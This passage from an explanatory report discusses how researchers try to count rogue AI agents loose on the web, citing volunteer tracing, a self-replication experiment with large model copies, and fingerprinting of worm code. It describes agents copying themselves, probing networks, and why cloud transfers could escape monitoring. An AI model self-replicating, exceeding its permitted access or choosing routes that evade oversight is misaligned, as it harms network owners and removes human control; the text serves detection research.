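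Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an AI researcher in Germany, had his own agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases in the published messages. A volunteer group he belongs to has traced likely agents to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds consist of only a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually can't tell who was running the agents.

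Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that a public server statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single news address tens of thousands of times. The count of 14 websites is a minimum. It can't be scaled up to estimate the total, because the volunteers didn't search a random sample of the web and could find only agents that had written something in public.

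None of these discoveries came from an Internet-wide scan or a network telescope. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's port-sweep alert, which worked because the agents were probing a network the company monitored.

### Reasons to expect that large numbers would be noticed

Some experts think a large population of agents with their own models would be hard to overlook. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which agents copied themselves to deliberately vulnerable machines. Each copy included a model file of about 119 GB, roughly 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Experts told Live Science that moving this much data across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, and that the largest models need too much computing power to spread this way.

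This argument works well for office and home networks, where a sudden 119 GB transfer is unusual, but less well for cloud networks, whose customers download models all the time. The transfer takes about 16 minutes on a gigabit connection and happens once per copy, after which the agent may send little besides text. In Guan and colleagues' worm, only the GPU hosts needed the model, and an agent that calls a commercial model doesn't need to transfer one.

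The need for GPUs limits how many agents can run their own models, but the limit is high. Guan and colleagues note that GPUs of the classes they used have shipped in the millions, and one GPU can serve several agents. Owners might notice that something else is using their hardware, and cloud companies might notice unpaid bills. Either would expose individual cases, but researchers would need to know how often owners notice to estimate a total.

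The best argument that rogue agents could be counted is that a large population would probably share software. If thousands of agents ran copies of one program, a single captured copy might provide a fingerprint for all of them, as Mirai's code did. But legitimate users may run the same program. Suppose 50 of the 54,000 exposed OpenClaw panels that Censys counted belonged to rogue agents. A perfect fingerprint for OpenClaw would find all 50, but more than 99.9% of the panels it detected would belong to other users.

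A fingerprint for something only the rogue agents have, such as the code a worm uses to copy itself, would avoid this. To make one, researchers would first need a copy of that code, which they would most likely find on a victim's machine.
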